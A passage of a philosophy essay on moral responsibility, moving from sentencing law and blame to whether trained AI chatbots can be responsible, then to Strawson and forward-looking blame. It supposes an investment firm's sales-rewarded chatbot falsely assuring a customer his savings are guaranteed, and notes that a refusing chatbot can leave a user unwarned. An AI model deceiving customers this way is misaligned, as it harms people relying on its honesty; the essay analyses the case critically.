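Each side can explain away the answers it dislikes. An incompatibilist can say that people forget about determinism when they read about a murdered family. A compatibilist can say that people misunderstand determinism until a concrete case shows them that a determined agent still thinks and chooses. Surveying more people would not show which side is right, because the two sides disagree about which answers to trust. The word "blame" is also ambiguous. A rating of 5 out of 7 could mean that Bill deserves blame in the basic sense, or only that people should condemn him to discourage others.

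The surveys bear on premises about what people ordinarily think, such as Galen Strawson's claim that people ordinarily accept the second step of his Basic Argument. Gill and Cerce's participants treated self-formation as only one consideration among others. This casts doubt on Strawson's claim, but it doesn't show that the ordinary view is right. Experiments on "ought implies can" likewise can show what people think about the principle, but not whether it is true.

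### A childhood that counts at sentencing

American courts treat an offender's past very differently at different stages of a case. In a capital trial, the jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty, and a separate hearing then determines whether the sentence is death or a lesser one. Three Supreme Court decisions have firmly established that the defendant's background is relevant at the second stage.

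Sandra Lockett was sentenced to death for driving the getaway car in a robbery in which an accomplice killed a pawnbroker. Ohio law let the judge consider only a few mitigating factors. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Supreme Court overturned her death sentence. Its leading opinion held that a sentencer must be allowed to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence.

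In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the trial judge thought the law did not allow him to consider the violent upbringing of Monty Lee Eddings, who was sixteen when he shot a police officer. The Supreme Court held that a sentencer may decide how much weight such evidence deserves, but may not refuse to consider it. In *Wiggins v. Smith* (2003), the Court set aside a death sentence because Kevin Wiggins's lawyers had not properly investigated his childhood, which included severe abuse by his mother and rape in foster care.

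These decisions entitle defendants to have their past considered, but not to a lighter sentence. A jury can hear all about a childhood like Harris's and still impose a death sentence. The Court has also declined to require the same individual consideration for adults who face prison rather than execution, though many judges consider childhood anyway.

### Why it is not a defence to guilt

A harsh childhood helps a defendant much less at the first stage. The best-known attempt to change this came in *United States v. Alexander*, in the early 1970s. Murdock, a Black defendant, had shot and killed two Marines in a Washington restaurant after one of them, he said, used a racial insult. His lawyer argued that a "rotten social background" had left him unable to control his reaction. The trial judge told the jury to disregard that background as such, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.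 Judge David Bazelon dissented, arguing that the jury should have been free to consider whether Murdock's background had impaired his self-control so much that it would be unjust to hold him responsible.

Richard Delgado developed the idea in a 1985 article, *"Rotten Social Background"*. He asked whether extreme deprivation might excuse a crime, for example by producing uncontrollable rage or cutting someone off from wider society's values. American courts have not accepted such a defence.

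One reason is that a conviction usually depends on what the defendant did and what he intended or knew. A brutal childhood may explain why Harris wanted to kill, but it does not show that he lacked the intent. Some defences, such as insanity and duress, can excuse people who intended what they did, but these depend on a serious incapacity or a threat at the time. The legal scholar Stephen Morse, who opposed Bazelon's proposal, argues that a cause is not in itself an excuse. He thinks an offender's childhood should excuse him only if it left him unable to reason properly or facing a choice so hard that no one could be expected to resist committing the crime.

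A verdict must be guilty or not guilty, but a sentence can reflect partial responsibility. Bazelon himself recognised the difficulty that an acquittal might release a dangerous man. If the state detained the man anyway, it would be confining someone it had just declared blameless.

This division resembles the one in Gill and Cerce's experiments. The court convicts Harris because he could have refrained, and may then punish him less because he did not make himself a killer. The division also fits Brink and Nelkin's view that the opportunity to avoid wrongdoing comes in degrees. But it does not justify every conviction. If someone's upbringing really had destroyed his ability to see or respond to moral reasons, Wolf's theory would excuse him altogether, and even a shorter sentence would punish him for something he was not responsible for.

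### Biological explanations and dangerous offenders

Evidence about an offender's past can also count against him, because the history that explains his violence may suggest that he will be violent again. In *The Double-Edged Sword* (2012), Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery examined a similar problem by giving 181 American state judges an imaginary case of a man convicted of aggravated battery. All the judges read expert evidence that he was a psychopath, and some also read a genetic and neurological explanation of the condition.

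The biological explanation reduced the average sentence from 13.93 to 12.83 years. It also raised the share of judges who listed at least one mitigating factor from 29.7% to 47.8%, though most still listed aggravating factors.

Gill and Cerce found that biological explanations, unlike life stories, lower blame by making people think the offender had less freedom of action. The judges may have reasoned the same way. But every mental trait has some basis in the brain, including Bill's selfishness about his rubbish, so describing that basis does not show that a person has less control. For judges who already knew how the psychopath reasoned and behaved, the biology was a reason for a shorter sentence only if it was also evidence that he found it harder to restrain himself.

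Judging an offender less responsible may not give them more freedom. In a comparable experiment with German judges, published by Johannes Fuss and colleagues in 2015, genetic evidence made the judges more likely to commit the offender to a psychiatric hospital and did not shorten prison sentences. On Peter Strawson's account, we would expect this risk when people come to see someone as a patient to manage.

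### The Crumbleys

Courts can also hold parents responsible for a child's crime without excusing the child. In November 2021, fifteen-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot dead four students at his high school in Oxford, Michigan. His father had bought him the gun four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, the school called in both parents about a violent drawing Ethan had made. They left him at school and didn't tell the staff about the gun.

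Ethan pleaded guilty to murder and terrorism. Because he was a minor, the judge had to consider his age and home life before imposing the harshest sentence available, life in prison without parole. The defence presented evidence that his parents had neglected him, but the judge imposed that sentence in December 2023. In 2024, separate juries convicted his mother Jennifer and his father James of involuntary manslaughter, and each was sentenced to ten to fifteen years in prison. Both parents appealed.

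The parents had argued before their trials that Ethan's own decision to shoot broke the causal link between their conduct and the deaths. The Michigan Court of Appeals disagreed in 2023, because a jury could find that the shooting was reasonably foreseeable. So the courts did not have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between Ethan and his parents. Similarly, Phillips and Shaw found that study participants' condemnation of a manipulator did not explain why they blamed the manipulated person less.

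The juries convicted the parents for carelessness about the gun and about the danger their son posed. They did not have to find that the parents had given him a murderer's character. It would be harder to convict the swindlers of their daughter's fraud on the same basis. If she was forty when she met the bus driver, a prosecutor would have to show that this particular loss was a foreseeable result of her parents' lessons in lying more than thirty years before.

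## Can an artificial system be responsible for what it was trained to do?

The built liar had an engineer who chose its disposition to deceive. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get their dispositions less directly, because developers train them instead of writing out how they should behave. Suppose the bus driver asks a chatbot on an investment firm's website whether the savings scheme is safe, and it answers that the government guarantees every penny. Whether the chatbot deserves blame depends partly on whether its training excuses it and partly on whether it is the kind of agent that could need an excuse. The example stipulated that the built liar understood what it was doing, but nobody can simply stipulate that a real system does.

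### How a language model gets its dispositions

Developers first "pretrain" a model on a vast collection of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a program adjusts the model's internal settings to make its predictions more accurate. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning at this stage, along with whatever values are implicit in the text. Both honest and dishonest people wrote that text, and with the right prompt the model can imitate either. Aydin and colleagues call the result a "mixture of personas".

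Post-training makes some of these ways of responding more likely than others. In one method, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes another method, in which developers write down principles and use them to generate criticisms and revisions of the model's answers, from which the model then learns. Developers can also reward a model for results. If the firm rewards its chatbot for completed sales, the chatbot may develop a tendency to reassure customers regardless of the facts, even if nobody at the firm wanted it to lie.

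### Upbringing or design?

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. According to Drechsler and Plump, he divided the task into a "child programme" and an "education process". Rewards and punishments would be only part of the education, and the teacher might not fully understand what was happening inside the machine.

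Post-training resembles the upbringing of the swindlers' daughter in some ways, since her parents also rewarded what they liked and could not be sure of the result. But developers have far more control than parents do. They choose nearly everything the model learns from, whereas the swindlers could not stop a grandmother their daughter loved from influencing her. Developers who dislike the result can also go back to an earlier version of the model and try again, which the swindlers could not do with their daughter.

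Still, developers have much less control than Diana had over Ernie, because they often cannot predict what a model will say to a particular customer. So training resembles design in how much the developers control, but they can foresee little of the result, as with upbringing.

Aydin and colleagues want training to become more like upbringing. They propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I", who might read *Moby Dick* or learn about forestry from a kind grandfather. The material would convey values from the start and progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard ethical dilemmas. They sketch a research programme but report no experiment that tests it.

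They hope such a model "couldn't even function" without following its values. That might make it safer, but it could also make it less responsible. By Haji and Cuypers's test, the training would be indoctrination if it left the model unable to recognise when acting on one of its values would be wrong, like the boy who can't protect his friend from a murderer because he is too terrified to lie.

If a pretrained model is only a mixture of personas, post-training is more like forming a first character than like brainwashing. The model already has a great deal of knowledge, but unlike Beth, it has no settled values to replace. The comparison with Beth would fit better if the firm took a chatbot that had been honest with customers for a year and retrained it over a weekend to close more sales.

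### Are designed agents like manipulated people?

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots could not be responsible even if they had all the capacities that responsibility requires. They base this on Mele's historical view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is not autonomous if other agents engineered its goals and values and it cannot shed them.
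2. Designers engineer a robot's goals and values, and the robot cannot shed them.
3. An agent that is not autonomous is not fit to be held responsible.
4. So robots are not fit to be held responsible, whatever their capacities.

They mean this to apply to every possible robot, and not only to those that exist now.

The argument stretches Mele's view, because a new robot, unlike Beth, has no judgement for anyone to bypass. The robot is more like Ernie, about whom Mele is undecided. It is also unclear why an inability to shed values should excuse robots but not people. Most adults could not stop loving their children, or lose their early sense of what is shameful, just by deciding to.

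Hakli and Mäkelä themselves note that programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after learning. This makes it harder to see the programmers as manipulators who gave the robot exactly the character they wanted. A robot may also acquire new goals by learning, just as people start life with inborn desires and acquire others. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that the designers still chose how the robot would learn. But a strict school also chooses how its pupils learn, and we do not usually think that they can never be responsible for anything.

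Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, reply that the argument concerns only some kinds of responsibility. If evil neuroscientists made a man ruthless, it may be unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. His ruthless acts are therefore attributable to him, and other people may disapprove of them and of him. Likewise, if the chatbot has a character, its training does not rule out that its lie expresses that character. But this reply does not answer the argument as it applies to accountability and basic desert.

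### How to design a responsible agent

Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025) goes further, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. The standard replies to cases such as Ernie's all allow for responsible designed agents, but each constrains the designer, some more severely than others. The replies discussed earlier in connection with Plum, Ernie and Beth suggest what these constraints might be.

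| If this view is right | A designer who wants a responsible agent should |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt's structural view | give it desires about which of its desires to act on, and let these govern what it does |
| McKenna's hard line | give it the capacities that make ordinary adults responsible |
| Bypassing (Mele) | not overwrite values that it has already developed and can assess |
| Taking responsibility (Fischer and Ravizza) | let it learn from experience that it is a fair target of blame |
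| The controller's intention (Deery and Nahmias) | not arrange things so that it will do one particular act whatever else changes |

The first two constraints concern only what the agent is like, so a designer could in principle meet them as soon as the agent is finished. Fischer and Ravizza's constraint is harder to meet. A developer could easily train a chatbot to say "I take full responsibility", but that would be close to the implanted self-image their theory is meant to rule out. The chatbot would need to form this view of itself from evidence, such as how its answers affect customers and how the customers respond. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations would have little chance to do so.

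In the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) was more pessimistic, arguing that designed systems generally lack autonomy, although some kinds of design might produce it. A machine could respond correctly to moral reasons by deferring to other people's moral judgements, but it would not then be responsible. Gudmunsen thought letting artificial agents evolve was more promising.

The point about deference matters for chatbots, because training on people's preferences can teach a model what its judges approve of without it understanding why. But children often start out the same way. The swindlers' daughter first learned which lies pleased her parents, and could only later ask whether they were right. So the question is whether a trained system can ever assess what it was taught, and we can't answer that from its origin alone.

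### Choice, desire and commitment

If having a designer does not rule out responsibility, we still have to find out whether present systems have the abilities that it requires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his earlier view that abilities belong to psychology and not to particles. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
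- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

To decide whether an artificial system has alternatives, List would ask whether we explain its behaviour much better by treating it as an agent that chooses. He would not inspect its algorithm. A thermostat fails this test because "it switches on below 18 degrees" explains everything it does. He thinks a chess computer fails too. A system might pass if it is so complex that nobody can explain it any other way. List would then say that it has alternatives as an agent, even if its algorithm is deterministic.

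Critics say that a language model has no stable beliefs that could explain what it does, because it gives different answers to different users. In reply, List cites an argument by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate internal representations of the world could help a model predict text. Whether a model has beliefs would then be a question for research. He also cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is some evidence that models represent facts, but it does not show that they want anything.

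List does not claim that any current system has free will. He thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and moral cognition. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but we do not hold them morally responsible.

Altehenger and colleagues require less, because they are concerned only with attributability. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same single goal. Each comes across a man lying in a narrow lane at night. Stopping would cause a delay and nobody is watching, so each drives over him. Travis's act shows that he does not care about the man's life. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is literally true of Tesber.

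They adopt a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which people are blameworthy for an act if they did it because they lacked a desire for something good, such as not killing. On one account of desire, wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. For example, if a dancer's steps become more reliable each time his partner smiles, he wants her to smile. If profit plays this role in Tesber's learning, Tesber wants profit, whether or not it feels anything.

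This account seems to imply that toddlers and dogs are blameworthy, since they also lack many good desires. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a missing desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had it. Similarly, a lack of rain explains why crops failed, but aliens' failure to bring eternal life to Earth does not explain why people die. They think a toddler could not easily have had a sophisticated desire to avoid killing people, whereas Tesber's programmers could easily have given Tesber that desire.

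It is odd, however, to make Tesber's blame depend on how easily its programmers could have changed it. If its software were very hard to modify, it would run the man over for the same reason and with the same indifference, but would apparently be less blameworthy. A better way to distinguish Tesber from the toddler is to ask what each understands about death, which makes Levy's argument about psychopaths relevant. Tesber detects a man and calculates a delay, but it may be indifferent only in the way the weather is, unless it has some grasp of what the man is about to lose.

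### The argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models are responsible for anything. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action and regard the action as its own. Such an agent must have thoughts that are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model and its output.

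The argument relies on how these models produce text. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet says this involves no weighing of reasons and no endorsement of the result. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer work the same way, so Keshet concludes that they only simulate deliberation.

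Keshet considers the compatibilist reply that responsibility requires only the right kind of causes, and answers that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a model does. But describing a mechanism statistically does not rule out reasons. A neuroscientist could describe the swindlers' daughter entirely in terms of cells and signals, and she might still have lied for a reason. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining but not of post-training in which a model produces answers and learns from how people or programs score them. That kind of training shapes a model by the results of what it says, as well as by which words usually follow which. It may still not give a model thoughts of its own, but anyone arguing that it does not would have to take this kind of training into account.

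Keshet's point about commitment is stronger. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, and later justify breaking them, without being committed to either statement. People are inconsistent too, but if the bus driver points out that the seller has contradicted herself, she has to withdraw something or explain herself, and he can expect her to remember the next day which she did. If a chatbot apologises and then tells the next customer the same lie, it is hard to see what the apology committed it to.

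### Could the chatbot have told the truth?

Suppose the bus driver asks whether his money is guaranteed, and the chatbot gives "Yes" a 70% probability and "No" 30%. The software happens to pick "Yes". Since it could have picked "No", someone might conclude that the chatbot could have told the truth, and therefore that "ought implies can" does not rule out its duty to be honest.

The chance of a different token does not make a chatbot able to be honest, because the chatbot has no control over which token appears. Developers can also set the software to always pick the most probable token. If the random choice were what made the chatbot able to be honest, a technician could abolish its duty to be honest by changing this setting. Galen Strawson's objection about luck in Kane's undetermined choices applies here too.

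A better test of the chatbot's ability is to keep the settings fixed and change the reasons it is given. If the bus driver had said he was about to invest everything he owned, "No" might have become far more likely. If so, the chatbot's answers depend on something that matters morally, roughly as Fischer and Ravizza require. If "Yes" stays at 70% whatever he says, the chatbot doesn't have this kind of control, even though it sometimes answers "No".

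### Moral judgements and bad smells

Responding to reasons also involves not being swayed by things that are not reasons. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested this with 30 short passages and 30 pictures, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. An unpleasant passage might describe a foul smell. The passage came before an unrelated moral question, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

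They gave the passages to three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B) and to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows the largest average effects of the unpleasant passages, in percentage points.

| Task | Compared with no passage | Compared with a neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two actions when one is clearly right | Right choice over 30 points less likely | Over 10 points less likely |
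| Judging 500 everyday actions | "It's wrong" over 20 points more likely | Over 15 points more likely |
| Judging 250 personal disputes from the website Reddit | "Everyone sucks here" 7.1 points more likely | 4.5 points more likely |

The fall of over 30 points occurred only in Llama, whose choices got worse after any passage, even a pleasant one. Much of that fall may just be because extra text confuses a small model. Comparing unpleasant passages with neutral ones better measures the effect of unpleasantness. GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect when it judged everyday actions or the Reddit disputes. Pictures had a much weaker effect than passages, always less than two points.

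Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the main test of choices, the models had to answer almost immediately, so the results reflect their snap judgements more than the answers they would give after reasoning.

These results are evidence that the smaller models are not responsive to reasons, but they are not decisive. A 1975 experiment that Shaw and colleagues cite found that people are also less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, and we do not usually exempt them from blame. A model that is swayed by irrelevant details may still respond to morally important ones. To find out whether it does, researchers would also have to change the morally important details and see whether its answers change to match.

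One of Qwen's explanations raises a different doubt. It based its answer about what the user would do partly on the possibility that an untidy roommate in the earlier passage might have put the user "in a bad mood". If so, the model was predicting how an irritated person would behave, not deciding how to act. That would tell us little about the model's own morals, just as a novelist's accurate prediction of what a villain will do next would tell us little about hers.

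### Rules that a system cannot obey

"Ought implies can" also limits the rules that developers can reasonably impose. Drechsler and Plump propose that a program should check a system's possible actions against explicit rules. Most rules have a priority, and more important rules outweigh less important ones. Others are strict, and the program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if another possible action breaks none. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie higher.

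The rules in the example conflict only because the system has just two options. If it could also refuse to answer, it might obey both. In general, a system can obey any number of absolute prohibitions at once by refusing to act, provided that refusing does not itself break one of them. But refusing may not be enough if the rules also require action. A system with an absolute duty to warn people of danger and an absolute duty to keep secrets will sooner or later be unable to fulfil both. Like the lifeguard with two drowning swimmers, it then has no duty to do both, and if anyone is at fault for the conflict, whoever wrote the rules is. Drechsler and Plump's program reports such cases to its developers.

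A developer who wants to avoid conflicts therefore has a reason to make every absolute rule a prohibition. But a refusal can let someone down. If the firm's chatbot refuses to discuss the scheme, it doesn't lie, but the bus driver may still lose his savings because nobody warned him.

The chatbot might still deserve credit for honesty even if a program blocked every lie. If the chatbot told the truth of its own accord, the program would be as irrelevant to its answer as Black was to Jones's theft.

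### The responsibility gap

If the chatbot is not a fit target of blame, and the firm's managers did not know it would lie, it may seem that nobody is to blame for the bus driver's loss. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, and Andreas Matthias discussed it in a 2004 article on machines that learn. Hakli and Mäkelä add that treating everyone involved as a group does not help, because the group may have no more knowledge or control than its members. They also reject the suggestion that people and machines could form a "hybrid" agent in which the machine bears part of the responsibility.

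The gap is probably smaller than this suggests. Blame rarely requires a person to foresee the exact harm, as Fischer and Tognazzini argued about Jeff, so the managers did not need to foresee this particular lie. If they rewarded a chatbot for sales and never checked whether it told the truth, they could have foreseen that it might mislead some customers, and they are to blame for taking that risk.

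Some harms will remain that nobody could have foreseen, even with proper care. There may be nobody to blame for these, as when a well-maintained bridge collapses in an unprecedented storm. The victims still need compensation, but civil liability can provide it even if nobody was at fault.

Altehenger and colleagues suggest that blaming the system might help close the gap, but only if the gap concerns attributability. Their view does not identify anyone to punish, or anyone who owes the bus driver an explanation. Keshet assigns all the responsibility to designers, users and institutions, and Shaw and colleagues also want to shift it to the people who build and deploy the models. For present systems, they seem right about accountability, since it is doubtful that a chatbot can commit itself to anything or grasp what the bus driver stands to lose.

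If some later system did have these abilities, its developers' blame would not automatically reduce its own. The Michigan courts convicted Ethan Crumbley's parents without lowering his sentence, and Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber's designers may be blameworthy as well as Tesber. The developers' conduct would affect the system's blame only if it had affected what the system could do, for example by leaving it unable to see why customers should hear the truth. The managers could not excuse themselves by pointing out that the chatbot knew better, because they would have taken the same risk with the bus driver's savings whatever it understood.

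## What is blame for, if nobody chose their character?

Suppose the bus driver accepts Galen Strawson's Basic Argument and concludes that the swindlers' daughter doesn't deserve blame in the basic sense, because she did not create the character she acted from. He is still angry with her and still has to decide whether to tell her so and whether to report her. Some philosophers think his anger never needed the kind of justification he has just given up. Others think blaming her might do enough good to be worthwhile.

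### Resentment and human relationships

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson argues that resentment and the other reactive attitudes are part of ordinary human relationships. People can sometimes take the objective attitude towards an ordinary adult, out of curiosity or as a refuge from the "strains of involvement". But Strawson thinks they cannot keep it up for long, and that anyone who took it towards everybody would be isolated.

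Strawson then asks whether determinism gives people a reason to drop these attitudes. He argues that people never excuse or exempt someone because they think his behaviour was determined, and that determinism does not imply that everyone is ignorant, deluded or immature. Parents gradually come to treat a growing child as responsible, but Strawson says it would be "grotesque" to think that the child's behaviour gradually stops being determined as they do so.

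Strawson's remark about people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their formative circumstances might exempt the daughter, since few parents teach a child to cry on cue. He thinks it can't exempt everyone, because abnormality cannot be the universal condition. But a deluded man is presumably exempt because he is unable to take part in ordinary relationships, not because he is unusual. If an epidemic left everyone deluded, delusion would no longer be abnormal, but nobody would be a fit target of resentment. So Strawson needs to show that determinism leaves people with the abilities that responsibility requires, and incompatibilists deny that it does.

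Strawson argues that it is useless to ask whether it would be rational to give up resentment if determinism is true, because giving it up is something "it is not in our nature to (be able to) do". This is a version of "ought implies can", applied to the people who blame rather than the people they blame. He adds that if we could choose, we should consider how far giving up resentment would enrich or impoverish human life, and that the truth of determinism would be irrelevant to the choice.

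Interpreters disagree about how much of the argument depends on this inability. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, some read Strawson as instead making the conceptual point that nobody can challenge a whole practice using notions the practice itself supplies.

### Can a natural practice be unfair?

Even if people can't stop feeling resentment, it may be unfair to act on it. A teacher marking her own son's exam may be unable to stop hoping he does well, but a generous mark would still be unfair, and she can ask a colleague to mark it. Similarly, the bus driver may be unable to stop resenting the daughter, but a judge can try not to let anyone's resentment lengthen the daughter's sentence. Strawson treats people's readiness to let offenders suffer as part of the same range of attitudes as resentment. Yet some victims resent a wrongdoer and still oppose punishing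 him, so people can apparently give up that readiness without giving up resentment.

If we could choose whether to blame people, determinism would probably be relevant to the choice. Any undeserved suffering that blame causes would be one of the losses to weigh, and whether people deserve to suffer may depend on whether determinism is true.

In 1995, the philosopher Rajendra Prasad found a gap in Strawson's argument about excuses and exemptions. Even if determinism does not imply ignorance, delusion or immaturity, it might by itself make resentment inappropriate. De Mesel reports in *Taking the Straight Path* (2022) that Strawson admitted his argument was either invalid or assumed its conclusion.

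Strawson then defended a more ordinary compatibilism. He agreed that people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, but took this to mean roughly that they knew what they were doing, had the means and opportunity to do something else, and were not under overwhelming compulsion. He thought we condemn a man who refused to help all the more if someone defends him by saying that helping "wasn't in his nature".

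Paul Russell had raised a similar problem in *Strawson's Way of Naturalizing Responsibility* (1992). Even if people need no justification for being prone to resentment in general, Strawson admits that particular instances of it can be inappropriate, and he does not rule out that determinism makes them all so.

*Freedom and Resentment* makes a good case that people would lose a great deal if they took the objective attitude towards everyone, even though it does not show that the daughter deserves the bus driver's resentment. Anyone who wants to give up basic desert should therefore explain how people could still treat each other as more than problems to manage.

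### Blame without desert

Pereboom tries to do this by keeping a forward-looking form of moral criticism. Caruso lists its aims as protection, reconciliation and moral formation. If the bus driver confronts the daughter, he may protect her next customer and help her see what her lie did to him. If she apologises and returns some of the money, they may also be reconciled. All of this can be worthwhile even if she does not deserve to suffer.

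The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common objection to views of this kind, that someone who blames others to get the best results treats them as objects to be manipulated. The objection would be good if the bus driver faked his anger because he had read that anger works. But if he tells her honestly what she did and why it was wrong, he gives her reasons and leaves her to respond. Strawson thought people cannot reason with someone towards whom their attitude is wholly objective, so Pereboom's criticism does not seem to require that attitude.

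Trakakis (2007), in *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?*, would go further and define responsibility itself by the effects of blame, as Schlick did. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave the example of Tommy, who has not done his homework. Blame is pointless if Tommy was ill, because scolding would not have made him do it, but blame may help if he was lazy.

Peter van Inwagen objects that such a view could justify blaming the wrong people. He imagines a man with a severe intellectual disability who doesn't know his own strength. Cruel bystanders goad him until he hits a parking inspector, who falls into a coma. A mob will lynch the man if the court acquits him, so the police and the court conspire to send him to prison. Trakakis replies that the police could probably protect him, and that the conspiracy would eventually be discovered and damage trust in the courts. These replies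 suggest that such cases would be rare, but they do not explain why imprisoning him is wrong. It is surely wrong mainly because he did not understand what he was doing, which would be true even if the conspiracy stayed secret.

### Quarantine

Moral criticism will not stop every dangerous offender. The state may isolate someone with a deadly infectious disease, even though she is not to blame for catching it, because other people have a right to protection. Pereboom argues that the state may detain dangerous offenders on the same grounds. Since they do not deserve to suffer, it must treat them no more harshly than safety requires and try to rehabilitate them. Because public health involves more than isolating the sick, Caruso's *The Public Health-Quarantine Model* extends the comparison and gives priority to preventing crime and to social justice.

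One objection is that people can be quarantined without having infected anyone. If danger is enough to justify detention, the state could apparently lock up people who have never committed a crime. A retributivist can say that such people don't deserve to be detained, but Pereboom and Caruso cannot. They can answer that people have a strong claim to liberty and that predictions of violence are unreliable. For example, detaining all the maltreated children in Widom's sample would have meant locking up more than four people who were not arrested for a violent crime for every one who was.

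This is a good reason not to detain people on current evidence, but it would lose its force if predictions became very accurate. Pereboom and Caruso would then have to accept detaining some people who had not yet harmed anyone. That may be less shocking than it sounds, since we already accept the same for carriers of deadly diseases. But unlike a carrier, who cannot choose not to be infectious, someone likely to commit a crime may still decide against it, and locking him up beforehand denies him that chance.

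Offenders who are no longer dangerous are also a problem for the quarantine model. If a man murders his brother over an inheritance and would never kill anyone else, the model gives the state no reason to detain him. Defenders could point out that letting him go might encourage others, but then the state would be detaining him to influence other people, which is not why we isolate the sick.

### Building the ability to respond to reasons

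In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that the practice of blame as a whole is justified because it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Each act of blame need not have that effect. The bus driver may therefore blame the daughter even if she is dying and cannot improve, just as a referee may award a penalty in the last minute of a match that is already decided.

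Pereboom could ask why she should suffer when it does no good in her case. Vargas might answer that she has benefited all her life from living among people whom blame has made more considerate. This seems a fair reason for her to put up with a reproach, but not with years in prison.

Victoria McGeer argues that when people hold someone responsible, they help create the capacity that responsibility requires. McGeer (2014) also reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist, though most readers see him as a critic of that approach. Strawson says that parents' dealings with young children are "rehearsals" that gradually become real instances of holding them responsible. McGeer thinks adults need other people's expectations too. Someone who could easily cheat a customer is more likely to notice the reasons against it if she expects to have to explain herself afterwards.

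McGeer's view need not insult adults by treating them like children who still need training, because adults who blame each other can argue back. If the daughter shows that the bus driver misheard her, he owes her an apology, and she can blame him if he refuses. The view becomes condescending only if the driver privately thinks that she can't do any better and expresses resentment as a teaching technique. He would then be doing what Strawson describes as pretending to quarrel.

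### Demands that help to create an ability

If McGeer is right, it can make sense to demand something of a person before she is able to do it. Suppose the daughter leaves home at eighteen and cannot yet bring herself to be honest with strangers. Her new employer insists on the truth and is dismayed whenever she lies. Six months later she can be honest, partly because he kept expecting it. If he had waited to demand honesty until she was capable of it, she might never have become capable.

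This is compatible with "ought implies can" if we specify when each duty applies. The principle implies that in January she has no duty to be honest that day. But she may already have a duty to be honest by July, since she can be with her employer's help. So his demand in January makes sense as a demand about the future. It does not follow that she deserves blame for the lies she told in her first week.

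The example also makes it harder to infer from someone's record that she can't do better. If nobody has ever expected honesty from her, her past lies are weak evidence of what she could do if someone expected it. But demands create abilities only in people who can respond to them. Reproaching a man with a broken leg will not enable him to run, and Fred's daughter probably could not have cured his agoraphobia by telling him how much he had hurt her.

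### Who is entitled to blame?

A wrongdoer can also challenge a particular person's right to blame her. Philosophers call this right standing, and people can lose it by being hypocrites or by having had a part in the wrong. A sales manager who set targets that no honest seller could meet has little standing to blame the daughter for lying.

The Chinese philosopher Mencius made a similar point about rulers in the fourth century BCE. In *Mencius* 1A7, he tells King Xuan of Qi that most people cannot keep a steady heart without a secure livelihood, and that without one they will stop at nothing. He says a ruler who lets them become destitute and then punishes their crimes is setting a trap for them. He advises the king to first make sure that people can support their parents and children.

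Mencius does not let the king himself plead inability. He distinguishes between what a person cannot do, such as jumping over the North Sea with Mount Tai under one arm, and what a person merely doesn't do, such as breaking off a twig for an elder. He thinks the king could care for his people but doesn't.

Mencius's point about destitution could support two conclusions. If poverty makes it almost impossible for a man not to steal, he has an excuse he can offer anyone, including the person he robbed. If he could have refrained, his victim can still blame him, but the king may lack the standing to condemn him because the king helped make him poor.

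Philosophers now discuss this problem in connection with unjust societies. Victor Tadros argued in 2009 that a state which unjustly leaves people poor may be complicit in their crimes, and so may lose its standing to hold them responsible even if they are responsible. In *Dark Ghettos* (2016), Tommie Shelby argues that a seriously unjust state may lack the standing to condemn offenders but may still punish some of them to protect others. This distinction matters because poor people are often victims of crime too, and would suffer if the state stopped protecting them. The quarantine model can use the distinction, since the state can detain someone for other people's safety without condemning him.

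Standing to blame does not depend only on whether the blame is effective. If the sales manager hid his part in setting the targets, his reproaches might be very effective, but he would still lack the standing to make them. So someone who justifies blame by its effects can't explain why hypocrites lack standing just by saying that nobody listens to them.

### Blaming machines

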